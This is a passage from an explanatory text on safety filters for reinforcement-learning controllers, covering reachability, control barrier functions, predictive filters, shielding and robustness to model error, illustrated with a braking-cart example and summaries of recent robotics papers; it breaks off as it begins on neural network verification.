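The action u must also stay within the actuators' limits. The filter chooses the safe action nearest to the policy's proposal, so it leaves a safe proposal unchanged.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, shows that filters from separate research traditions have the same parts: a test of whether an action is safe, a fallback controller that could keep the machine safe afterwards, and a rule for changing the action. The filter only has to make sure that the fallback could always run, so the fallback may never be used. On this view, Simplex is a filter that changes an unsafe action by switching entirely to the fallback.

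With several actuators, the nearest safe action is not always the best one. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by braking, steering or both, and that, in suitable units, the two corrections must add up to at least 2. The nearest safe action uses 1 of each. If a steering correction of size s reduces future reward by s², and a braking correction of size b reduces it by 9b², the best mixture is 0.2 of braking and 1.8 of steering, which reduces future reward by 3.6 instead of 10.

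In *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, Lin and Xu (2026) choose such weights from the policy's learned estimate of future reward, by measuring how quickly the estimate falls as the action moves away from the preferred one. They prove that this gives the best safe action if the estimate is exactly quadratic, and they bound the loss if it isn't. The weights don't affect safety, because the filter still chooses from the same set of actions. They have tested the method only on a simulated quadrotor.

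All this assumes that the filter can tell which actions lead to safe states. Engineers have four main ways of working that out.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the whole safe set before the machine runs. The designer writes a margin g(x) that is negative wherever the machine breaks a constraint. For the cart, g is the distance d. The method then calculates V(x), the smallest margin the machine will ever have from state x if the controller always does the best thing and the disturbance always does the worst:

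V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

A computer solves this equation on a grid of states:

1. Set V(x) = g(x) at every grid point.
2. At each point, try every action with every disturbance, and look up V in the state that results.
3. Take the action whose worst result is best. Set V(x) to that result or to g(x), whichever is smaller.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

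The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. For the approaching cart with no disturbance, V equals the margin b.

While the machine runs, the filter predicts the next state and looks up that state's value. If the value is negative, the filter applies the best action found in step 3. Hsu and colleagues describe, for example, a quadrotor that learned to hover in wind while a fallback of this kind kept it safe.

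The drawback is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 values for each variable, the cart's two variables require 2,500 points, six variables require about 16 billion, and ten require about 10¹⁷. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but a filter that relies on such an approximation is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

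### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function doesn't have to describe the largest safe set. The designer needs a function b that is non-negative only in states that satisfy the constraints, and for which some permitted action always meets the barrier condition

b(next) − b(now) ≥ −α(b(now))

The designer chooses the function α, which is zero at b = 0 and rises with b. The machine can therefore approach the edge of the safe set quickly from far away but must slow its approach as it gets closer. If α(b) never exceeds b, then b can't fall below zero.

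The filter chooses the action nearest to the policy's proposal that meets this condition. Take the cart at d = 12 and v = 10, where b = 2 and the policy proposes +2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds at acceleration u, the margin is

b(next) = 1 − 0.205u − 0.001u²

Suppose the designer sets α(b) = 0.2·b, so that b may fall by at most 20% per step. Then b(next) must be at least 1.6, which requires an acceleration of −2.97 m/s² or lower. The filter therefore replaces the proposed speed increase with moderate braking. If b only has to stay non-negative, the filter allows any acceleration up to 4.77 m/s² and leaves the proposed action unchanged.

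| Largest permitted fall in b per step | Lowest permitted b (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Action when the policy proposes +2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| 20% | 1.6 | −2.97 | −2.97 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.0 | +4.77 | +2.00 |

Many barrier filters apply the condition to the rate at which b changes instead of to a whole step. For the cart, this rate is −v·(1 + u/5), which is linear in u. If b may fall at up to 2·b per second, roughly 20% per step, the limit on u is −3 m/s², almost the same as before. When the condition is linear in the action and the filter minimises a squared distance, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

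### What caution costs

At 10 m/s, a filter that only requires b ≥ 0 permits full acceleration until the cart is 12.05 metres from the wall. With the 20% rule, the filter starts to restrict acceleration at 20.25 metres.

Suppose a policy that has learned nothing about walls proposes full acceleration at every step of the 20-metre run from rest. With b ≥ 0, the filter produces the fastest safe run, in which the cart reaches 10 m/s, switches from full acceleration to full braking in one step, and takes 4.0 seconds. With the 20% rule, the cart reaches 8.6 m/s and takes about 4.2 seconds, but it moves from acceleration to braking gradually.

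For a machine that carries passengers, a smoother ride may be worth the 0.2 seconds. As with Simplex, the least restrictive filters can make the machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set. A more cautious rule also tolerates larger errors in the filter's model.

The larger difficulty is finding b. Suppose the designer had used the cart's distance d as the barrier function and applied the 20% rule to it. At 10 m/s, the cart covers about a metre per step, so the rule wouldn't require braking until d was about 5 metres, but the cart needs 10 metres to stop. As Kim points out, position alone can't describe safety for a machine with inertia.

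A common fix is a high-order barrier function, which applies the condition first to the distance and then to the result of that step. For the cart, the first application might give the speed limit v ≤ 0.5·d, and the second makes the cart brake early enough to respect it. With full braking available, this works within 20 metres of the wall. But it allows only 6 m/s at 12 metres, although the cart could stop in time from almost 11 m/s. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods for constructing barrier functions tend to work only for restricted classes of system. If V from the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation is smooth enough, it can serve as a barrier function for the largest safe set, but the designer then has to calculate V.

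### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does most of its work while the machine runs. It needs only a small safe set worked out in advance, such as the states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall. At each step, it searches for a plan that

- starts with an action as close as possible to the policy's proposal,
- satisfies every constraint for the next N steps, and
- ends in the small safe set.

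As in model predictive control, the machine carries out only the first action of each plan before the filter plans again. If the filter can't find a new plan, the machine continues with the last successful one, as in Black-Box Simplex. To allow for disturbances, the designer can tighten the constraints used for planning so that every path the machine might actually follow satisfies the original constraints.

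The length of the plan limits the safe set. A plan that starts at 10 m/s with one step at +2 m/s² and ends with the cart at rest needs 22 steps. A filter that plans only 10 steps ahead can't guarantee a stop from more than 5 m/s, so it would keep the cart at or below that speed even if the wall were a kilometre away. Longer plans enlarge the safe set but take longer to compute, especially for systems with many state variables or complicated constraints.

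### Shielding

A shield usually blocks unsafe actions instead of looking for the nearest safe one. In its original form in computer science, it uses a model with a finite number of states. Before the shield is used, a computer removes every state that breaks a rule. It then removes every state from which no action is certain to avoid the removed states, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. This produces a table of the actions permitted in each remaining state. The method suits rules that are hard to express as a formula, such as "never open both valves at once".

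For a machine with continuous states, the designer has to divide the states into cells, and the shield has to treat a whole cell as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Suppose the cart's cells are 1 metre by 1 m/s. The state d = 12, v = 10 is then in the same cell as d = 12, v = 10.99, from which the cart can't stop in time. The shield therefore treats both states as unsafe, although the cart has a margin of 2 metres in the first. Smaller cells exclude fewer safe states, but the designer needs more of them, as with the Hamilton-Jacobi grid.

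Model predictive shielding replaces the table with a simulation of the proposed action followed by a fallback controller. It allows the action if the simulated machine safely reaches a state it can remain in. Some Simplex monitors use the same check. The method works for systems with many state variables, but it misses safe states from which its particular fallback controller cannot rescue the machine.

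### How the methods compare

| Method | Safe set it finds | Number of state variables | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The largest possible, apart from grid errors | About six | Look up a value |
| Control barrier function | Depends on the function, often smaller | No fixed limit, but good functions become harder to find | Solve a small quadratic program |
| Predictive safety filter | States from which a plan reaches safety in N steps | Limited by the time available for planning | Optimise a whole plan |
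| Shield with a table | The largest that the cells can represent | Few, because the cells multiply | Look up permitted actions |
| Shield with a simulation | States from which the fallback succeeds | Many, if the simulator is fast enough | Simulate the fallback |

The time a filter takes also depends on how many machines it coordinates. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports timings for a barrier filter that prevents collisions in a team of robots. The filter took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for 20, which is a third of the time between actions. Going from three robots to 20 raises the number of pairs that could collide from three to 190.

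### Does filtering lower the best achievable performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy can still learn the best behaviour when a filter is used, although many researchers have suspected otherwise. The paper appears in the proceedings of the 2026 IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI.

Oh and colleagues prove a theorem about a perfect filter, whose every output keeps the machine in the largest safe set and which never changes an action that is already safe. The policy trains with this filter switched on, as if the filter were part of the machine. They then compare the highest reward any policy can earn through the filter with the highest reward any policy can earn without ever leaving the safe set.

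Write φ(a) for the action that comes out when the policy proposes a. The best total reward from a state s, with the filter on, satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(a)) + γ·E[V(next state)] }

The best safe policy satisfies the same equation, except that the maximum is taken only over safe actions. The filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The two maxima are therefore equal, and the equations are the same. Because of the discount factor γ, the equation has only one solution, so the best rewards are also the same.

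The cart example shows why the filter has to be permissive. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the b ≥ 0 filter can output anything from −5 to +4.77 m/s², which covers every safe action. The 20% filter can output only −5 to −2.97 m/s². It blocks safe actions used in the fastest run, so training cannot recover the lost 0.2 seconds.

The theorem also requires that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the reward and the filter don't change over time. If its conditions hold, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind will also converge with the filter on, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The guarantee applies only if the same filter stays on after training.

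Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated wheeled robot. In one, the robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing a wall. They used two imperfect filters, each with a fallback controller trained by RL. One filter used a neural network to check whether the next state was safe. The other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps and checked that the robot came to a stop.

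The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter based on a network's output allowed some, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation (CPO) or ordinary RL whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the two unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter earned clearly more, probably because the filter kept it from spending training time on runs that ended at the wall.

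The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. Training the fallback had already taken two million steps. A team that wants to train on a real robot without accidents would still need to train the fallback in a simulator. The simulating filter's task was also unusually easy, because the robot can stop and is safe when stopped.

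### Learning a better fallback

Many machines have too many state variables for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid and no obvious barrier function. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a large safe set for such machines by training the fallback controller, without having to trust what it has learned. Their method, PS2-RL, works as follows:

1. Find a small set of states around a steady condition, such as hovering, and a simple controller that provably keeps the machine there.
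2. Train a fallback policy to reach this small set as quickly as possible without breaking a constraint.
3. While the machine runs, simulate the fallback from the current state. Calculate how a small change in the current action would alter the margins along the simulated path and at its end.
4. Use these results as barrier conditions, and find the nearest action that meets them all.
5. Train the task policy with this correction built in as its last layer, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how the correction responds to each proposal.

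The safe set consists of the states from which the fallback reaches the small set in simulation. If the fallback is poorly trained, the safe set shrinks and the machine becomes slower or less accurate, but it stays safe. The proof requires a known model with no random disturbances, a starting state inside the safe set and sufficiently frequent control steps.

The harder of two simulated tests used a quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop that reached a height of 3.5 metres without passing a ceiling at 3 metres, so some tracking error was unavoidable. Each method ran for 10,000 episodes, divided among ten separately trained policies.

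| Method | Typical position error | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method, no filter | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Large fixed penalty, no filter | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| High-order barrier filter | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed fallback | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a learned fallback | 0.59 m | 100% |

Three of the four filtered methods followed the loop less accurately than the policy trained with a large penalty, so a filter with a small safe set can reduce performance more than a large penalty does. The high-order barrier filter did worst because its condition could correct the thrust but did not use the drone's ability to rotate. Training the fallback increased the share of relevant states from which the drone could recover, from 60% to 84% overall and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling.

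In the easier test, a vehicle with three state variables had to stay in a lane. Yun and colleagues could compare their safe set with the largest possible one, computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. When they simulated the fallback for longer, their set covered 98% of the largest set at the only speed they examined.

Each decision for the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Adding two walls increased the number of conditions from 110 to 312, but raised the time only to 0.82 milliseconds. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on a real drone, where wind and model errors would violate the assumptions of the proof.

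### Can the filter come off after training?

A policy can still depend on a safety filter after training with it for millions of steps. When Yun and colleagues removed the correction layer from their trained quadrotor policy, its safety fell from 100% to 0%. When they instead trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards, safety was 100%, but tracking was 41–45% worse.

Training with the filter on deprives the policy of information it would need to act safely without the filter. At the edge of the cart's safe set, where b = 0, the b ≥ 0 filter replaces every proposed acceleration from −5 to +5 m/s² with full braking. All these proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, so the reward does not train the policy to propose braking. The filter also keeps the machine out of near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of recovering from one. When Gadipudi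 and colleagues trained a standard RL policy for three simulated robots with a filter on and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

They nevertheless argue that some filters should be removed. A filter for a whole team of robots needs every robot's state and proposed action at every step, which requires constant communication and computing time. Yang and colleagues gave a similar reason for running their humanoid without a filter, although removing the filter made their simulated point robot fail more often.

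Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training so that the policy learns what the filter knows:

1. The filter stays on throughout training, so the robots never collide.
2. The policy learns only from the actions that the robots carried out. It never learns a value for the unsafe proposals that the filter corrected.
3. The computer invents states in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle and moving towards it.
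4. In each invented state, the filter corrects the action of a simple reference controller, and the policy learns to imitate the result. No robot has to visit these states.

They also prove a limit on how far a policy that imitates the filter imperfectly can violate the safety constraint. Suppose the filter lets a safety margin h shrink no faster than κ·h per second, and the policy exceeds the permitted rate by at most ν metres per second. Once h is below zero, the condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least κ·|h|. If the policy falls short of this rate by ν, h stops falling when κ·|h| = ν, so it never drops below −ν/κ. With κ = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 m/s, the robots can come at most 5 centimetres too close, however long they run. If the filter used in training kept them 10 centimetres further apart than necessary, they would not collide.

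This version of the proof covers robots that reach a commanded velocity instantly. For robots with momentum, the corresponding bound can use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests instead. Policies that received only information about nearby robots and obstacles had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, 300 in each of six settings. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of about 1% on the collision rate in any one setting. Policies that received information about the whole scene collided in 7–8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

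The invented states helped most when conditions differed from those in training. In tests with 16 robots instead of the three used in training, a policy trained with the invented states collided in 7% of episodes, while one trained without them collided in every episode.

The team then flew three or five small Crazyflie quadrotors at a time among obstacles made of stacked buckets, with no filter running. External cameras supplied the drones' positions, and a computer on the ground ran the policies. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. This result is good evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to real drones, but one failure in 18 flights is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24%.

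The argument for keeping the filter on is that its guarantee, like that of Simplex, survives any change to the policy. Without the filter, the bound of ν/κ is valid only if ν holds in every state the robots reach. Gadipudi and colleagues measured how well their policies imitated the filter on average, in states they had chosen. To turn this into a limit on the probability of a collision, they have to assume that the robots don't meet any kind of state much more often in use than in that sample. A new obstacle shape or a faulty sensor could break this assumption without any sign in the training figures.

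The computation a joint filter requires is an obstacle for large teams, but not for a single machine whose filter runs in under a millisecond. For teams, other researchers have split the filter so that each robot enforces its own share of the conditions, without a central computation. Training a policy to imitate the filter is still worthwhile if the filter stays on, because the filter will then intervene less often. A robot can also check, without solving an optimisation problem, whether its next action meets its share of the barrier conditions. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to use this check to find states that need more training, but a robot could also use it to decide when to hand over to a backup controller.

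## What happens when the safety filter's model is wrong?

A safety filter predicts the result of each action with a model, so its guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. Suppose the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5. The cart is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. The filter still calculates a margin of 12 − 10²/(2·5) = 2 metres. But the cart now needs 10²/(2·3) ≈ 16.7 metres to stop, and even if it brakes fully immediately, it hits the wall at √(10² − 2·3·12) ≈ 5.3 m/s.

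If the filter only requires b ≥ 0, it does not brake at this point. It lets the policy coast for another two metres, and the cart then hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. Under full braking, b would stay constant if the model were right, but on the wet floor it falls by 40 centimetres for every metre the cart travels. The fault can therefore be detected from the measurements, but by then the cart can no longer stop in time.

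The designer can restore the guarantee by assuming a deceleration of 3 m/s² from the start and using b = d − v²/6. This lowers the highest permitted speed at 12 metres from 10.95 to 8.49 m/s on both wet and dry floors.

### Robust filters

A robust filter keeps the machine safe under every disturbance within an assumed bound. For the cart, let the real acceleration be u + w, where w can be anything between −W and +W. The filter accepts an action only if, for every such w, the next state is in a safe set that allows for the same worst case at every later step. It can therefore count on only 5 − W of braking.

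| Disturbance bound W (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Highest permitted speed at 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10.0 m | 10.95 m/s |
| 1 | 4 | 12.5 m | 9.80 m/s |
| 2 | 3 | 16.7 m | 8.49 m/s |
| 3 | 2 | 25.0 m | 6.93 m/s |
| 4 | 1 | 50.0 m | 4.90 m/s |

At W = 5 the worst disturbance cancels the brakes completely, so the filter can't let the cart move toward the wall at any speed. A designer therefore can't just pick a huge bound to be safe.

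The designer can derive the bound from physics. Friction limits braking to about 9.8 m/s² times the friction coefficient, so braking at 3 m/s² requires a coefficient of at least about 0.31. The designer can look up the lowest coefficient for these wheels on wet concrete, but that value doesn't apply if the concrete is oily.

Data can give a tighter bound. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, estimates the prediction error at each state and gives a standard deviation that grows with distance from the recorded data. The filter can then allow for errors within, say, three standard deviations of the estimate. Proofs for such bounds assume that the error varies smoothly, at a rate the designer has to specify. The bounds also depend on which inputs the process receives. If these are only distance, speed and command, a thousand runs on a dry floor will make the bound narrow at 12 metres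 and 10 m/s, and it will stay narrow when the floor is wet.

An ensemble is several networks trained to make the same prediction, and the filter uses their disagreement as the bound on its model's error. The cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested made a similar allowance. Ensembles work for large systems, but networks trained only on dry floors can all make the same wrong prediction on a wet one.

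### Measuring the error on held-out data

A more direct method is to compare the model's predictions with data that played no part in fitting it. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a model based on an idea of the mathematician Bernard Koopman: curved, nonlinear motion can become linear if one describes the state with enough extra quantities. Their filter works as follows:

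1. Turn each recorded state into a longer list of features z, made up of the state itself and a set of bell-shaped functions of it.
2. Fit matrices A and B so that the next features are close to A·z + B·u.
3. Write the barrier function h as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.
4. On held-out steps, measure how far the predicted h was from the real one. Take a high percentile of these errors, such as the 95th, as the error margin ρ.
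5. While the machine runs, find the action nearest to the policy's proposal for which h(A·z + B·u) ≥ (1 − η)·h(z) + ρ, where η is a constant between 0 and 1.

If the model's error never exceeds ρ, the real h after the step is at least (1 − η)·h(z), so it can't become negative. The condition is linear in u, so the optimisation is quick even though the machine is nonlinear.

In the cart example, the error arises because the fixed matrix B gives u the same effect at every speed. The features are d, v and v², so the margin b = d − v²/10 is a weighted sum of them, as required. However, one step changes v² by 0.2·v·u + 0.01·u², which depends on speed. If B matches the effect at 5 m/s, the predicted b can be off by half a metre when the cart brakes fully at 10 m/s. A ρ large enough to cover this error also restricts the cart at speeds where the model is accurate.

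In simulated tests of balancing and moving a pole on a cart, the method broke no constraints and earned at least as much reward as the same learning algorithm without a filter. In tests with two simulated running robots that had a speed limit, the errors were large, the filter often found no action that met its condition, and violations fell only in some settings. Kushwaha and Biron suggest calculating ρ before training, because a large value predicts that the filter won't work well.

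### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its next error with a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Suppose an engineer measures the model's error on 99 held-out steps and uses the 95th smallest as ρ. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than ρ is at least 95%.

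The 95% is an average over all steps. If the cart spends 4% of its time close to the wall, the margin could be too small at every one of those steps and the 95% figure would still hold. The figure also applies to one step at a time. At ten steps a second, an error rate of 5% means one uncovered step every two seconds on average.

Covering a whole run takes far more data. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and two constraints, and the designer wants a 98% chance that ρ covers every error. Splitting the 2% risk equally across all the checks allows each one to fail only once in 100,000 times, which requires about 100,000 calibration steps. With the 2,000 calibration steps in Kushwaha and Biron's example, the formula sets ρ to infinity. They write that this makes the constraint trivially satisfied, but their condition adds ρ to what the action must achieve, so no action could satisfy it.

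The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration steps together with the new one doesn't change their joint probability. A wet floor breaks this assumption. Suppose dry runs gave ρ = 5 centimetres. On the wet floor, one step of full braking at 10 m/s leaves b 39 centimetres below the prediction. Changing the policy can also break the assumption, because the new policy takes the machine into different states. Kushwaha and Biron collect their calibration data once, with random or simple controllers, and then train a policy that keeps changing. They acknowledge that the guarantee generally doesn't hold during training, and recommend comparing the actual errors with ρ while the machine runs.

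### Limiting the total disturbance

If the disturbance is bounded only at each step, the filter has to be designed to withstand the worst disturbance at every step, but someone who bumps into the cart pushes hard only briefly. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) therefore bounds the total disturbance instead. It defines J(x) as the smallest total disturbance effort that could make the machine fail from state x while a fixed fallback controller is running.

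For the cart, let the fallback be full braking and measure effort as the speed that pushes add. The cheapest way to cause a crash is one shove right away, because the extra speed then has the longest time to carry the cart forward. This gives

J = √(10·d) − v

or 0.95 m/s at d = 12 and v = 10.

J is the least disturbance effort that can make the machine fail while the fallback runs. The designer chooses a budget D, and the filter lets the policy act while J is above D and otherwise runs the fallback. If the machine starts with J ≥ D, disturbances that total less than D can't make it fail. J is zero at failure, so before any failure there is a last moment when J equals D. The fallback runs from then on, so causing the failure takes an effort of at least D.

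A shove of 5 m/s² lasting 0.1 seconds adds 0.5 m/s, which is within a budget of 0.95 m/s. A filter that allows for a disturbance of 5 m/s² at every step would have to keep the cart from approaching the wall at all. But the wet floor reduces braking by 2 m/s² for as long as the cart brakes, which uses up the same budget in less than half a second. A budget suits brief disturbances such as gusts and collisions, while a bound on each step is better for lasting ones such as worn brakes or a slippery floor.

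For complicated machines, one network learns to cause failures with as little effort as possible, and another learns a fallback that makes failures harder to cause. In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five others that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes swerved towards it. Filters with a small bound on each step allowed too many collisions, and those with a large bound often stopped the robot from crossing. The LEAP filter balanced safety and progress better than any of them.

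The team also tested a real four-legged robot that had to pass four waypoints while a small drone kept turning unexpectedly towards it. In training, the simulated drone had always flown straight. LEAP did best on both safety and progress, ahead of a filter with a bound on each step. However, as So and colleagues point out, the proof applies to the exact J, not to the network's estimate. If the adversary network fails to find an easy way to cause a crash, the estimate of J is too high and the filter intervenes too late.

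### When no action passes the test

Adding an error margin to an existing filter can leave it with no permitted action. Suppose the designer notices the 39 centimetre error and sets ρ = 0.4 metres, but keeps the dry-floor formula for b. With η = 0.2, the predicted margin must be at least 0.8·b + 0.4. Full braking gives the largest predicted margin, but in the model it leaves b unchanged, so the condition can hold only if b is at least 2 metres. At b = 1, the optimisation has no solution. The designer needs a new barrier function for the weaker brakes, b = d − v²/6, as well as a margin for the remaining errors.

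When no action meets the filter's condition, the software still has to send the brakes a command. Kushwaha and Biron let the filter violate the condition by an amount called slack, and add a penalty for slack to the objective. This way, the filter always returns an action, but the guarantee doesn't apply at steps where it uses slack. If the penalty is too small, the filter may allow a larger violation to stay close to the policy's proposed action. The LEAP filter instead runs its fallback, and a predictive safety filter continues with its last successful plan.

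Actuator limits can cause the same problem less visibly. A cart moving at 10 m/s with 8 metres left to stop needs 6.25 m/s² of braking. If its brakes deliver at most 5 m/s², a filter that ignores this limit still finds a solution and reports no error, but the cart crashes. Both the optimisation and the calculation of the safe set have to include actuator limits.

A perfect model of the brakes doesn't help if the filter has the wrong state. If the speed sensor reads 9 m/s when the cart is moving at 10, then at 9 metres from the wall the filter calculates a margin of +0.9 metres, while the true margin is −1. If the designer knows that distance readings are within 0.5 metres and speed readings within 0.5 m/s, the filter can use the worst state consistent with them:

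b = (d − 0.5) − (v + 0.5)²/10

At a reading of 12 metres and 10 m/s, this leaves a margin of about 0.5 metres instead of 2.

Delay also leaves the filter using an out-of-date state. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the highest safe speed at 12 metres falls from 10.95 to 10 m/s. In a simulation by So and colleagues, six robots swapped places while their acceleration lagged behind the commands, which had not happened in training. A filter with a bound on each step coped with moderate lag but got much worse under long lag, while LEAP degraded less.

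### When the filter itself is learned

Without a good model or a barrier function, a network can learn which actions are safe. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning with a special reward. Each safe step adds up to 1 point, depending on the distance from danger, and entering an unsafe state brings a large penalty that grows with time to offset discounting. With perfect learning, an action's expected total reward is positive if the machine can still stay safe after taking it and negative otherwise. The filter replaces any action whose predicted total is zero or below.

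The proof requires this perfect score. In practice the designer raises the threshold above zero and hopes this covers the network's errors. Sue and colleagues tried the filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. Their learned simulator had a typical error of 15 degrees, and the limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The filter kept the real limb within the limit only after they raised the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative. Finding such a threshold by trial and error on a dangerous machine could cause the accidents the filter is meant to prevent.

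Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold automatically. Their filter, ACoFi, switches to a learned safe policy when the task policy's action looks too risky. After each step it checks whether the predicted safety score was too high, and by how much. It then uses a percentile of these past errors as a margin, and changes the percentile through a working error rate a:

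a ← a + λ·(α − e)

Here e is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and α is the error rate the designer will accept. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers a by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. A lower a means a larger margin. In the long run, at most about one step in five can therefore be a miss, even if conditions change and the data are not exchangeable.

This limits how often the filter is wrong but not when the errors occur, and the filter has to make errors before it can react to them. If a starts at 0.2, 100 successes in a row on the dry floor raise it to 1.2. The rule sets the margin to zero whenever a is above 1, so the cart would reach the wet floor with no margin. The filter would then need five misses to bring a back to 1. At ten steps a second and 10 m/s, the cart travels 5 metres in that time.

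Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that used camera images to steer towards a goal. The car's task policy ignored obstacles. In some tests, they randomly changed the car's speed or steering at every step, which they had not done in training. The table shows the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, in which the safety score was too low.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
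|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In a harder task with movable obstacles, ACoFi with α = 0.1 reduced such steps to 20 per 1,000, from 140 with the fixed threshold. But the car reached only 0.8 goals per run, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter. The step counts are based on the same learned score that the filter uses, not on collisions, so both the counts and the filter miss any danger the network fails to recognise.

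A safety guarantee can still hold when part of the system is learned, provided something else checks that part. For example, the PS2-RL method of Yun and colleagues simulates its learned fallback before relying on it.

### A filter with a proof in unfamiliar surroundings

*SAFTER* uses a hand-designed fallback, and its tests show how much a real system's performance can differ from what was proved about its filter. A four-legged robot navigates between obstacles using 120 laser distance readings. Ten times a second, the filter predicts how the robot would move if it started to stop, and checks each reading against the robot's predicted position at 20 moments over the next four seconds. It combines these 2,400 checks and a few others into one smooth function, whose value is slightly below the smallest margin, so that a single formula gives the correction.

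The researchers trained policies on five maps and tested them on three new ones, with 500 simulated runs per map. These are the shares of runs in which the robot reached its goal:

| Method | Similar layout, more obstacles | Narrower passages | New obstacle shapes, tightest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter that checks only the current state | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
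| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SAFTER's checks with an optimiser instead of the formula | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |

Checking whether the robot could still stop made a large difference. On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one map and 23 of 30 on another, while the filter that checks only the current state succeeded in 17 and 5. The formula mainly saves time. It takes 2.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5.7 for the optimiser, but the optimiser did better on two of the three maps.

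*SAFTER* proves that its filter keeps a simplified robot safe, but on the hardest map the actual robot collided or fell in 38.6% of runs. The proof assumes that the robot follows commands exactly, that the filter acts continuously, and that the laser readings show every obstacle. The real filter acts ten times a second, and a separate learned policy has to move the legs as commanded.

Even with the filter, the failure rate depended on the policy. In one experiment, the researchers kept the same filter but trained the policy with a cruder estimate of how the filter changes the policy's actions. Failures on the hardest map rose from 38.6% to 93.8%. If the guarantee had held, the filter would have prevented collisions under both policies. Engineers who retrain a policy behind such a filter therefore need to test the two together again.

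## Can a policy's behaviour be proved for conditions nobody tested?

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas a test shows what a policy does for one input. For example, an engineer might prove that the cart's policy brakes at every speed between 9 and 11 m/s when the wall is 10 metres away, without testing any of the infinitely many speeds in that range. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula.

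### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 2, and two hidden units, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x). The output y is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Both x − 1 and 1 − x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The calculation allows both units to output 1 at the same time, but the first does so only at x = 2 and the second only at x = 0.

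Splitting the input range at x = 1 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 1 and 2, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole input range, so the property holds.

Many verification programs alternate between bounding and branching in this way:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole input set.
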